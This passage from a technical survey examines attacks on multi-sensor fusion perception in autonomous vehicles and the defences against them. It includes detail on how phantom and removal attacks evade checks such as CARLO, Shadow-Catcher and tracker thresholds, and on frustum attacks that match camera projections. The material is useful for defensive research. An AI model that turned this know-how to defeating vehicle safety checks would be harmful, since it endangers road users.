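An error Δ in the camera features adds W_a Δ to the result, and nothing in the LiDAR term cancels it. A small weight limits the damage only if the error is also small. In the linear example, an error of 2.5 in both components of the less important source changes the output by 5, as much as an error of 0.5 in the dominant one. How much a source contributes on ordinary data therefore doesn't limit how much an attacker can change the output through it.

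The road patch defeated only the two BEVFusion models. Both process images with a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, so a pattern on the road can affect the features of a pedestrian several metres away. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use a convolutional network, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods of the image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects themselves. They measured this with a sensitivity map rather than a new attack, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that the image network was the cause.

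The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, and the researchers computed each road patch for one place. The mAP figures come from 245 frames of a single scene. In a test at different distances, a larger road patch worked well up to 9 metres and had almost no effect at 10. For a physical test, the researchers photographed a printed patch and replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with the photographs. Average confidence in three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. A real camera recorded the patch, but the LiDAR data came from the original recording, so the researchers did not test the attack on a vehicle with both sensors running.

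### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The six fusion models were among the most accurate available in 2022, and researchers still test some of them. For example, *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacked BEVFusion and DeepInteraction through both inputs at once.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine cameras with radar. They simulated eight ways of blurring or distorting the front-camera image, including the motion blur that sound can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, and three ways of corrupting the radar points. They corrupted only one channel at a time. The table gives mAP for the two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN. Their clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so each corrupted score can be compared only with the clean score for the same channel.

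| Corrupted channel | Condition | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| Camera | Strong vertical motion blur | 27.2 | 35.4 |
| Radar | None | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Radar | 70% of points removed | 37.0 | 55.9 |
| Radar | 50% more points added as ghosts | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| Radar | Distances wrong by 200% | 36.5 | 53.0 |

Blurring the camera image lowered each detector's score by about a quarter, and the average probably understates the harm. At their strongest settings, all eight image attacks reduced RADIANT's score to between 27.0 and 28.5 and CRN's to between 35.3 and 37.3. The similar results suggest that the detectors had already lost most of what they could detect through the front camera, while the other five cameras kept the average up.

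Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of radar corruption to how these designs use radar. The camera typically proposes objects first, and the model keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter works like a rule that both sensors must detect an object. It discards a radar ghost where the camera detects nothing, but it would also discard a genuine echo from a pedestrian the camera missed. A model that resists false radar data this way may lose the help radar could give when the camera fails.

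The radar corruptions were also fairly crude. Adding 50% more points does not simulate a consistent false car with a plausible distance and speed, so the result is weak evidence about deliberate spoofing. The study also didn't include camera-only versions of the detectors, so it can't show whether radar reduced the damage from blur.

Camera-LiDAR models often depend mainly on the LiDAR instead. According to *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), TransFusion relies heavily on LiDAR to propose objects and uses images only as an auxiliary input. Its accuracy fell significantly when the LiDAR lost part of its field of view, although the cameras still covered the whole scene. In the ATLAS tests, LoGoNet, another camera-LiDAR detector, similarly missed every target in the 20-degree LiDAR removal attack. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures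 via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) attributes such losses to dependencies between the channels, which leave the model unable to use an intact channel properly once the other fails.

Fusion also introduces a weakness, because the data from the different sensors has to describe the same moment. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that the DejaVu attack delayed LiDAR data by a single frame and cut the mAP of 3D detection by 88.5%. Every measurement in the delayed frame could be correct, but the objects in it would no longer line up with the camera image.

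### When a second sensor reduced the harm

The clearest recent evidence for fusion comes from natural kinds of damage. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) simulated a dirty or fogged camera lens and, separately, heavy LiDAR loss by deleting points at random. They didn't retrain BEVFusion for either condition.

| Input | mAP, clean | mAP, camera soiled | mAP, LiDAR points deleted |
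|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | not affected |
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | not affected | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

With the LiDAR data damaged, the fused model scored 16 points higher than the damaged LiDAR alone and 14.5 points higher than the clean camera alone. It was therefore combining the remaining LiDAR data with the image, not just switching to the better sensor. With the camera soiled instead, the fused model still scored 1 point higher than clean LiDAR alone, so even the soiled camera was useful.

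These results are consistent with the road patch's success against the same family of models. Dirt on the lens removes information from the camera, and the fused model loses little because the camera is its less important input. A computed patch adds features that push the output in a direction the attacker chooses. Deleting LiDAR points at random also leaves some points on many objects, while a removal attack can delete every point on one pedestrian.

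A fused model can work without one of its channels. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector, trained with channels sometimes missing, kept 85.2% of its mAP with no camera data and 67.3% with no LiDAR data. But a missing channel is easier to handle than a forged one, because the system can detect that the data is absent.

The evidence doesn't favour one stage of fusion over the others. Wang and colleagues found early fusion better against only one kind of attack, and its advantage largely disappeared once the models were trained on attacks. Zhou and colleagues also tested three models that estimate depth. Strong Gaussian blur roughly doubled the average error of DORN, which joins features late in the network, and of RC-PDA, which joins them earlier. Strong vertical motion blur more than quadrupled DORN's error but raised RC-PDA's less than threefold. The third model, Cam&mmWave, had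 about five times its normal error under either kind of blur.

When a system fuses finished boxes, a corrupted image can't change the LiDAR's boxes, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the result then depends on how much weight the system gives each sensor. Baidu's Apollo gave LiDAR more weight, and Cheng and colleagues think this is probably why an earlier attack on LiDAR alone succeeded against it. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes that attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, as defeating all eight perception algorithms tested, including those that used cameras. Keeping the boxes separate shows when the sensors disagree, but the system still has to decide which sensor to rely on.

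## Training and network designs for the loss of one sensor

Channel dropout prepares a fusion model for a failed sensor by randomly removing one sensor's data during training. For each training example, the software blanks the camera images, the LiDAR points or neither. The labels stay the same, so the loss penalises the network for every object it misses with the remaining sensor.

Designers choose how often to drop a sensor during training. *MambaFusion*, whose detector kept most of its accuracy without cameras, used a dropout probability of 15%. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* describes a detector, MoME, trained with the camera blanked in a third of cases and the LiDAR in another third. The same paper compares earlier detectors on the nuScenes driving data with one sensor missing. The table gives their mean average precision (mAP).

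| Detector | Both sensors | No cameras | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 60.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 53.9 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 0.0 |

CMT and MetaBEV were trained with channel dropout, and UniBEV is also designed for missing sensors. The other four models detected almost nothing without LiDAR, even though DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores 34.9 on the same data. Dropout therefore seems to recover roughly what the cameras could do alone. It matters much less when the cameras fail, since TransFusion did as well as CMT in that case.

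Training with dropout does not obviously lower scores on clean data, since CMT is within 0.2 points of the best score in the table. This evidence is weak because the detectors differ in much more than their training. A proper test would train one detector with and without dropout.

The CMT result is also in dispute. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, measured an mAP of only 0.26 for CMT with cameras alone, compared with 38.3 in the other test. They say CMT's training masked only the camera images, which would explain why it can't work without LiDAR but not why the other test produced a much higher score.

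### Noise on the worst single source

A sensor can also keep delivering data that is partly wrong. Kim and Ghosh train for this case with a loss that counts only the most damaging single source:

L_worst = max over i of L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ))

Here L is the detector's ordinary loss, y the correct answer, f the model, and εᵢ the noise added to source i while the other sources stay clean. Training alternates between two kinds of step:

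- On a clean step, the model trains on intact data as usual.
- On a noisy step, the software adds noise to the camera alone and computes the loss, then does the same for the LiDAR alone. It updates the model using only the larger loss.

A faster version skips the comparison and corrupts the sources in turn.

Adding noise to every source at once looks like a harder exercise, but it doesn't aim at the worst single failure. The linear model from the previous section shows why. Let the squared weights be 1 for the component that only source 1 measures, 5 for the component that only source 2 measures, and 2 for the shared component. If the noise has variance σ² in every component, the expected squared error is

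σ²(1 + g₁²) with source 1 noisy, and σ²(5 + g₂²) with source 2 noisy

where g₁ and g₂ are the shares of the shared weight, and g₁ + g₂ = √2. With both sources noisy, the errors add up to σ²(6 + g₁² + g₂²). An even split minimises this sum at 7σ², but leaves an error of 5.5σ² when only source 2 is noisy. Moving all the shared weight to source 1 lowers that worst case to 5σ², while source 1 alone then gives 3σ². The sum rises to 8σ², so training with noise on both sources would reject this better solution.

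The improvement in this example is only 9%, and it disappears if the two unshared weights are equal. Kim and Ghosh also analysed a simple classifier under computed perturbations of limited size, and found that training on all sources at once was just as good unless the unshared weights were very unequal. The theory therefore gives a fairly modest reason to prefer the new loss.

The experiments showed a larger difference. Kim and Ghosh trained AVOD, the camera-LiDAR detector, to find cars in KITTI. The heavy noise had a standard deviation of 191 on the image's 0-to-255 scale and 15 centimetres in the LiDAR coordinates. The table gives average precision (AP) for 3D boxes, and the noisy columns show the result for whichever sensor's noise lowered AP more.

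| Training | Clean, easy cars | Clean, moderate cars | One source noisy, easy cars | One source noisy, moderate cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.4 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| Noise on both sources at once | 76.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 52.7 |
| Worst-single-source loss | 76.3 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
| Noise on each source in turn | 77.5 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 57.6 |

With the new loss, noise lowered the score for easy cars by about 5 points instead of 29. The gap between the two sources also shrank from 26.7 points to 3.7, so the detector depended less on one of them.

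Kim and Ghosh say that their method preserves accuracy on clean data. That holds for easy cars and for hard ones, where AP fell only from 66.9 to 66.5, but AP for moderate cars fell by 5.6 points. All three kinds of noise training caused about the same drop, so the new loss function is probably not the specific cause.

### A layer that mixes features selectively

Kim and Ghosh also changed how the network merges its sources. AVOD turns each sensor's data into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern. It then averages the first camera map with the first LiDAR map, the second with the second, and so on, even if the paired maps respond to unrelated things. The new layer puts all the maps in one stack and learns its own mixture for each output map:

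ẑⱼ = φ(Σₖ wⱼₖ zₖ)

where zₖ is an input map, wⱼₖ its weight in output map j, and φ a simple nonlinear function. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero. A pattern that only the camera detects can then pass through without being averaged with LiDAR values that have nothing to do with it.

Without noise training, this layer raised AP on easy cars from 47.4 to 62.0 when one source was noisy. AP on clean data was 77.8 for easy cars but 67.7 for moderate ones, again about 5 points below the original.

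The fusion layer also weakens the case for the worst-single-source loss. With the layer in place and one source noisy, training with noise on both sources at once gave an AP of 74.2 on easy cars, compared with 68.2 for the worst-single-source loss. On moderate cars the worst-single-source loss did better, with 60.4 against 58.3. Kim and Ghosh then tried a different corruption, which kept 16 of the LiDAR's 64 laser beams or deleted three of every four image rows. The worst-single-source loss did best there, with 73.3 on easy cars against 65.7 for corrupting both sources together. The better choice seems to depend on the fusion layer and the type of damage.

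### Training on computed perturbations

Adversarial training replaces the random noise with a perturbation computed to do the most damage:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner step searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss, within a fixed size limit. The outer step adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss on that perturbed input. Training repeats both steps because each update to θ changes which perturbation is worst.

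Adversarial training on one channel usually made the other more vulnerable, so Wang and colleagues tried perturbing both together. They also compared perturbing the whole input with perturbing only the boxes around cars. The table gives the mAP of their early fusion model on clean KITTI data. Without adversarial training, it was 47.8.

| Channel perturbed in training | Whole input | Only inside car boxes |
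|---|---|---|
| Camera | 41.1 | 44.1 |
| LiDAR | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Both | 42.4 | 44.6 |

In return, joint training added little robustness. It made early fusion somewhat more robust to perturbations of the whole image or the whole point cloud, but every jointly trained fusion model was less robust to LiDAR perturbations confined to cars than the same model without joint training. *Safety in Embodied AI* presents joint training as the countermeasure to cross-channel harm, which is more than these measurements support.

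Joint training with perturbations inside the car boxes almost always worked better than joint training with perturbations across the whole input, even when the test perturbed the whole input. Wang and colleagues think the stronger whole-input perturbations make the model too conservative. In one example, the trained detector drew far too large a box around a car, which is safe in a sense but useless for deciding whether the next lane is free.

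### Finding the channel that disagrees

Adversarial training tries to make the whole model tolerate bad data. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, instead trained a small network to identify the bad channel so that the fusion step can leave it out. For three channels, the defence works as follows:

1. Each channel passes through its own feature network, which has already trained on clean data and stays fixed.
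2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities, one for each channel being corrupted and one for none being corrupted.
3. Four small fusion networks run in parallel. Three of them each leave out a different channel, and the fourth uses everything.
4. The model adds up their outputs, weighted by the four probabilities.

If z stands for the features, eᵢ for the fusion networks and oᵢ for the probabilities, the result is

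z_out = Σᵢ oᵢ(z) eᵢ(z)

During training, the odd-one-out network learns to identify the perturbed channel from perturbations computed against the complete model, including the defence. On KITTI, this required training only 3.3% of the model's parameters.

Like a majority vote among sensors, the method needs at least three channels, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong.

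Yang and colleagues compared this with two other methods, which were also trained on computed perturbations. One was their rebuilt version of Kim and Ghosh's approach. The other was reliability gating, in which a small network estimates a weight for each channel's features and multiplies the features by it before fusion. The table gives AP for pedestrians at KITTI's medium difficulty. The "known culprit" results come from a separate model for each case that never receives the attacked channel, so they show what could be achieved if the attacked channel were always identified correctly.

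| Method | Clean | Camera attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Channel-mixing layer, robust training | 64.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Reliability gating, robust training | 74.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Odd-one-out | 79.9 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Known culprit | – | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

These results are strong, particularly because the attacker knew about the defence. On clean data, the defence scored 1.6 points lower for pedestrians, 2.3 for cyclists and 3.0 for cars than the better of two ordinary fusion models, despite the claim of no degradation in the paper's abstract.

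How well this carries over to a real car depends on the third channel. Yang and colleagues used the camera image, a depth map from the LiDAR and a stereo depth map computed from a pair of cameras, and perturbed each separately in software. On the road, glare in a camera would disturb both the image and the stereo depth map, and the two corrupted channels might then override the LiDAR. A radar would be a more independent third channel, but its coarse data overlaps less with the data from the other two.

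The odd-one-out network is less accurate when the channels share less information, because they are harder to compare. On KITTI, where the three channels overlap heavily, it was right 93% to 98% of the time. On kitchen videos with images, motion and sound, it was right for 66.8% of clean inputs and 73.4% of inputs with an attacked image. When the kitchen videos were attacked, ordinary fusion recognised none of the actions, while the defended model recognised 17% to 22%, down from 31% on clean data.

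### Designs that switch between sensors

Some newer detectors choose which sensors to use for each object. MoME has three decoders, the networks that produce the final boxes. One uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features and one uses both. For each candidate object, a router picks one decoder based on the camera and LiDAR features near the object's position. It can send a distant pedestrian with hardly any LiDAR points to the camera decoder and a nearby car in the same scene to the combined one.

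MoME trains its decoders and router separately to protect accuracy on clean data. All three decoders first learn from intact data. Training then freezes them and drops sensors at random, so only the router learns from the damaged examples. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* reports that MoME beats CMT by 4.2 points without LiDAR and 1.9 without cameras, which puts MoME at about 42.5 and 63.6 respectively.

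*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) extends this design with an estimate of conditions in the whole scene. Training aligns the estimate with short text descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. The router then combines it with the features around each object. The full system scored 71.1 on clean data, compared with 70.7 for a single fusion decoder, so the gain in robustness did not lower the clean-data score. In simulated fog it scored 69.2, compared with 61.4 for CMT and 54.1 for BEVFusion. The lead was much smaller in snow, 64.8 to 63.5.

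The router accounts for most of the improvement on clean data. Three decoders scored 52.4 without a router and 70.8 with one, and the scene estimate added the last 0.3. Training everything at once instead of in stages gave 65.7. These comparisons all use clean data, so they don't show which part produced the large gain in fog.

Switching does not help when every sensor fails at once. For this case, ModalPatch, an add-on developed by Li and colleagues, stores features from the last six frames and uses them to predict the missing current features. It also estimates how uncertain each part of the prediction is. It then uses the camera and LiDAR features to correct each other, giving less weight to the uncertain parts. The detector needs no retraining, and ModalPatch changes nothing while both sensors work, so accuracy on clean data stays the same.

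Li and colleagues tested it by dropping each sensor independently at random. At a drop rate of 50%, both sensors are missing in a quarter of frames, and a detector without memory can't find anything in those frames. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | No loss | 30% dropped | 30%, with ModalPatch | 50% dropped | 50%, with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
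| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 45.4 | 59.0 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

The price is speed. At the 50% drop rate, the average fell from 5.3 frames a second to 4.9 on one graphics card.

Random drops are an easier case for this method, because even at a 50% drop rate a given sensor is missing for six frames in a row only 1.6% of the time. Jamming a LiDAR for several seconds is harder to handle. The memory for that sensor would soon contain only the module's own predictions, and a pedestrian who stepped out during the outage would not be in it.

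Other add-ons modify the merged features. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) report that a module with 3.3 million parameters brings gains of 1.2% when cameras drop out and 4.4 points of mAP in low light. To preserve performance on clean data, the module starts from a design that changes the features very little. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) gives BEVFusion a new fusion step for a missing or corrupted channel and reports substantial improvements on the MultiCorrupt benchmark.

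### Corruptions that training did not include

All of these methods learn from examples of damage, so they may fail on other kinds, although this risk seems smaller than one might expect for missing data. MoME's router trained only on the complete loss of a sensor, yet its largest reported gain over CMT, 6.7 points, came when the LiDAR covered just a 120-degree sector. The router uses only the features near an object, and outside the sector those are much the same as they would be with no LiDAR at all. SARFusion's results in bad weather also came without fine-tuning for those conditions, although its training included simulated degradation and descriptions of the weather.

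One test in the MoME paper resembles a removal attack, because it deletes the LiDAR points inside an object's box with a probability of 50%. CMT's mAP fell only from 70.3 to 66.7, while TransFusion's fell from 66.9 to 34.6. Something in the designs or the test besides channel dropout must also matter, because BEVFusion-MIT still scored 63.2, even though it finds almost nothing when the whole LiDAR is missing.

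The objection is much stronger for deliberate perturbations. Wang and colleagues trained models on perturbations of the whole image, and these models did poorly against perturbations confined to cars. Kim and Ghosh's main results test each model only on the type of corruption it was trained on, so they can't show how it would do on other types. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the rebuilt version of their method did badly even against the kind of attack it was trained on.

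Forged data is the hardest case for a router. A router trained on blanked sensors learns to recognise missing data, but a phantom car made of injected LiDAR points supplies plenty of data in the right place. The router could send that candidate to the LiDAR decoder, and the camera's view of an empty road would then not affect the decision. The published tests of MoME, SARFusion and ModalPatch cover lost and degraded data but not convincing forgeries. ModalPatch would not activate during such an attack because no sensor is missing.

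The odd-one-out method is better suited to forgery because it compares the channels' content. But its training examples changed each value by at most about 6% of its range. A phantom car changes the values in a small region by far more, and nobody has shown that the network would flag it.

### Guarantees for small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output, whatever method the attacker uses, so it doesn't depend on having the right examples. *MMCert* (2024) notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences supported only by experiments. It offers a guarantee for models with several input channels, which *Safety in Embodied AI* calls the first of its kind. The guarantee holds if the attacker changes no more than a set number of elements, such as pixels, in each channel, however much each one changes.

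Randomised ablation, an earlier technique that *MMCert* compares itself with, shows how such a proof can work. The system makes many copies of the input, keeps a small random part of each and lets the model vote. Suppose every copy keeps 0.1% of the image pixels and 0.1% of the LiDAR points, and 90% of the copies vote "pedestrian" at some location. An attacker who changes r elements can affect at most a share of

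1 − 0.999^r

of the copies, because the rest contain none of the changed elements. Overturning the vote takes 40% of them, so the answer is safe for up to about 510 changed elements, however drastic the changes. *MMCert* reports that applying this technique directly to several channels gives weaker guarantees than its own method, because the attacker has a separate limit in each channel.

In the earlier camera example, a pedestrian 30 metres away covers about 1,360 pixels, so a patch of glare over her would exceed the limit. Keeping only 0.01% of each input would raise the limit to about 5,100 elements, but the model would then have to recognise her from a tenth as much data. Larger guarantees therefore tend to reduce accuracy on clean input. Blinding the camera changes every pixel, which exceeds any useful limit.

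*COMMIT* (2024) certifies fusion systems against structured changes, such as rotating an object. It adds random noise to copies of both channels, runs the detector on each and takes the median of every output, for example a box's position. The median is hard to move. If a change to the input has total length ‖δ‖ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new median must lie between the

Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(‖δ‖/σ)

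percentiles of the original outputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a change half as long as σ, those are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If they put the pedestrian at 29.6 and 30.4 metres, no such change can move the median outside that range.

But ‖δ‖ measures the total change over the whole input. If a total of σ/2 is spread evenly over a million pixel values, each value can change by only σ/2000. *COMMIT* extends the method to structured changes because a few parameters, such as an angle, can describe a change to many values. That helps with a rotated car, but interference from a lamp or a laser doesn't necessarily follow such a simple pattern.

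Both techniques also multiply the computing time. Li and colleagues measured 5.3 frames a second for ordinary fusion detectors. At that speed, running 1,000 copies of one frame on the same graphics card would take about three minutes.

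## Cross-checks between sensors, and attacks on several sensors at once

A consistency check takes less computation than a certified defence. It tests whether the data could have come from a real scene, or whether two sensors describe the same scene, and raises an alarm if not. It doesn't restore objects missing from the data, such as a pedestrian. Its usefulness depends on the detection rate (the share of attacks that trigger the alarm), the false alarm rate (the share of genuine objects that trigger it) and the delay before the alarm.

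### Shadows and point counts in one LiDAR scan

A solid car blocks laser beams, so a scan should contain almost no points directly behind it. Sun and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that sparse phantom cars could fool detectors, built a check called CARLO on this rule. For each box that the detector reports, it computes roughly

g = N_behind / N_total

where N_total is the number of points in the cone of beams that passes through the box, and N_behind is the number of those points beyond it. For a real car, g is close to zero. For a phantom of 60 points where a real car would return 2,000, about 97% of the beams carry on to whatever lies behind, so g is about 0.97. CARLO cut the attack's mean success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. SVF, a detector that learns the same cue during training, cut it to about 2.3%.

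A simpler check is to count the points on an object. The count falls with the square of the object's distance, so that car would return 60 points from nearly six times as far away.

Both checks have weakened now that lasers can inject thousands of points instead of 200. When a LiDAR keeps only the strongest echo, each forged point replaces the real point behind it, so a dense phantom creates its own shadow. The 5.5% attack success rate reported for CARLO is therefore poor evidence of how well it stops current attacks.

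*Shadow-Catcher* examines an object's whole shadow, the region that the object should leave empty. It identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. At that rate, a scan with 52 objects, the average in the Waymo data, would take between 0.16 and 1.1 seconds to check, but a LiDAR typically completes a scan every 0.1 seconds. If 10 of every 607 genuine objects lack a recognisable shadow, as in the KITTI data, a check for missing shadows would also falsely flag nearly one genuine object per scan. A car would probably have to limit the check to objects in its path.

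An attacker could also slow the system down. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, describes Groundswell, an attack that adds phantom objects to camera images until the detector runs too slowly for real-time use. A check that runs once per object would have the same weakness.

In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used false LiDAR shadows to make detectors report objects that weren't there. Their defence, BB-Validator, checks the boxes the detector proposes. They report that it stopped the attack every time while keeping detection accuracy high, but that result covers only this kind of attack.

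### Random distances, hidden cars and mirrors

The high-frequency removal attack leaves different evidence, because it gives each affected measurement a random distance. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, IEEE Sensors Journal, July 2025) covers both spoofing at high speed and long distance and how to detect it.

A rough calculation supports Sato and colleagues' view that flooding should be easy to recognise. Suppose the false distances are spread evenly over 100 metres. The distances of two neighbouring points then differ by less than 1 metre only about 2% of the time, whereas on a wall or the back of a truck almost all neighbours are that close. A 20-degree sector with a beam every 0.2 degrees has about 100 pairs of neighbours in each row. Flooding would leave only about 2 of these pairs close, so a single scan would show the difference. Trees and wire fences also produce scattered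 distances, so the false alarm rate would depend on the surroundings. Counting close pairs would not detect an injected object with a smooth surface.

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, ACM CCS 2025) describes a defence against attackers who place physical objects near a vehicle so that the detector misses it, rather than forging a signal. A generative model estimates where the vehicle's surface should be by predicting the surface points directly. The software then removes points that appear to come from the attacker's objects before the scan reaches the detector.

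The defence doesn't need to know the number, shape or position of the objects in advance. The paper reports high detection rates and minimal latency in simulation and in real-world tests. However, it defines the detection rate as the share of attacked scans in which the defence finds the hidden vehicle, so the rate doesn't measure how often the software would remove genuine points from an ordinary scan.

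All of these checks work on points that the LiDAR has already produced. Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a spoofer can evade such checks by giving forged points the same relationships to their surroundings as real ones. They therefore test the light signal itself. Pulse fingerprinting also works on the light signal.

Checking that light came from the LiDAR itself doesn't stop mirror attacks, because a mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulses by a different route. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add phantom obstacles to a scan and to hide real ones. According to USENIX's summary of the conference version, a mirror of 0.18 square metres produced false detections that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The errors triggered emergency braking in a full vehicle running Autoware.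 The researchers call defence against such real but misleading echoes an open challenge.

### Objects that appear without approaching

A car travelling at 60 km/h gets 1.7 metres closer to a stationary obstacle with each LiDAR scan. On an open road, an obstacle detectable from 80 metres should appear in about 36 scans before it is 20 metres away. If it first appears at 20 metres, either something was hiding it or the data is wrong. The software can test this by checking whether earlier scans recorded empty space at that position. The same test works in reverse for removal attacks, because a car shouldn't vanish while in full view.

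This check catches a phantom that starts close to the car, but not one that starts far away and approaches normally, like the ghost wall that Sato and colleagues kept at a fixed place on the road. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly, so the software must keep track of which areas it couldn't observe. Waiting for more scans would reduce false alarms, but a car at 60 km/h travels 5 metres every three scans.

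Once a tracker follows an object, it can test each new measurement. It predicts a position ẑ, receives a measured position z, and raises an alarm if

|z − ẑ| > kσ

where σ is the normal error and k sets the sensitivity. With k = 3 and normally distributed errors, a genuine measurement fails 0.27% of the time. A car tracking 50 objects at 10 scans a second makes 500 tests a second, so it would raise more than one false alarm every second. With k = 5, it would raise about one an hour. But if σ is 20 centimetres, the limit is then 1 metre, and an attacker can move a phantom by 90 centimetres per scan, or 9 metres per second, without triggering an alarm. The tracker soon treats that motion as the object's real speed, and the difference shrinks further.

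In drone experiments by Asif, Veksler and colleagues, summarised by USENIX, a trained attack program altered a drone's sensor data in small, physically plausible steps. The experiments tested two of the most advanced detectors, and more than 95% of attacks caused no alarm on one and more than 90% caused none on the other. The attack still moved a single drone's landing point by up to about 11 metres. The tests ran partly on real flight hardware but did not involve free flight.

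Attackers can also exploit delays in cross-checking. In a paper at the same conference, Han and Kim disturbed a drone's rotation sensor. The disturbance affects the controls immediately, but the software detects the inconsistency only when slower satellite position updates arrive. Their attack steered drones into a target region 10 metres in radius more than 85% of the time and also worked on real drones.

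### Comparing a LiDAR object with the camera and radar

To compare a LiDAR object with a camera image, the software calculates where the object should appear in the picture. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up or down and Z metres ahead lands at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z

measured in pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera detects nothing there, the software has found a disagreement. It can make the comparison within one frame.

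Checking LiDAR data against camera images catches simple LiDAR injection. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that earlier LiDAR spoofing attacks did not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion, because the false points had no counterpart in the image.

Software that explicitly compares the sensors can also detect a removal attack. Cao and colleagues attacked only the LiDAR and hid objects from models that fuse camera and LiDAR data. The camera still recorded those objects, so a separate check could have flagged them. Their attack affects only one LiDAR at a time, so a second LiDAR covering the same area could also expose it.

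However, a single disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. If the camera misses 5% of real objects, a scene with 52 objects will average two or three disagreements per frame without any attack. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) proposes a monitor that treats disagreement probabilistically, which fits this problem better than a fixed rule. It also proposes track-to-track fusion, in which the system builds separate tracks from each sensor's data and then merges them.

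Such a monitor could treat a missing camera detection as evidence that a car reported by the LiDAR is a phantom. Suppose the camera misses 5% of real cars and has a 1% false-alarm rate, so that it detects nothing for 99% of phantoms. One frame without a camera detection then multiplies the odds that the car is a phantom by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. Radar provides weaker evidence about pedestrians: if it misses 30% of them, a missing echo multiplies the odds by only 3.3.

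More frames add evidence only if their errors are independent. A camera that misses a pedestrian because her coat is dark will probably miss her in the next frame too. Counting each of these frames as new evidence would make the monitor overconfident.

The system must also decide which sensor is wrong. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) addresses this for cameras and LiDAR. It simulates the camera attack by adding a blurred bright spot to the image, on the reasoning that an attacker needs only to mislead the model, not blind the camera completely. With two cameras and a LiDAR, the system has two separate distance measurements, one from stereo matching and one from laser timing. A disagreement between them doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

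### False points along the camera's line of sight

The projection equations also show how to defeat the comparison. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves u and v unchanged, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel. An attacker can place false LiDAR points anywhere along the lines of sight to a real car, and they will still match its image. This is called the frustum attack because the cone-shaped region containing these lines is a frustum.

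This attack defeated all eight perception algorithms that Hallyburton and colleagues tested. They added the points in software, within limits that earlier laser experiments had demonstrated. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack also evaded CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher. The attack can continue over many frames, so the tracker may accept the false position as real motion.

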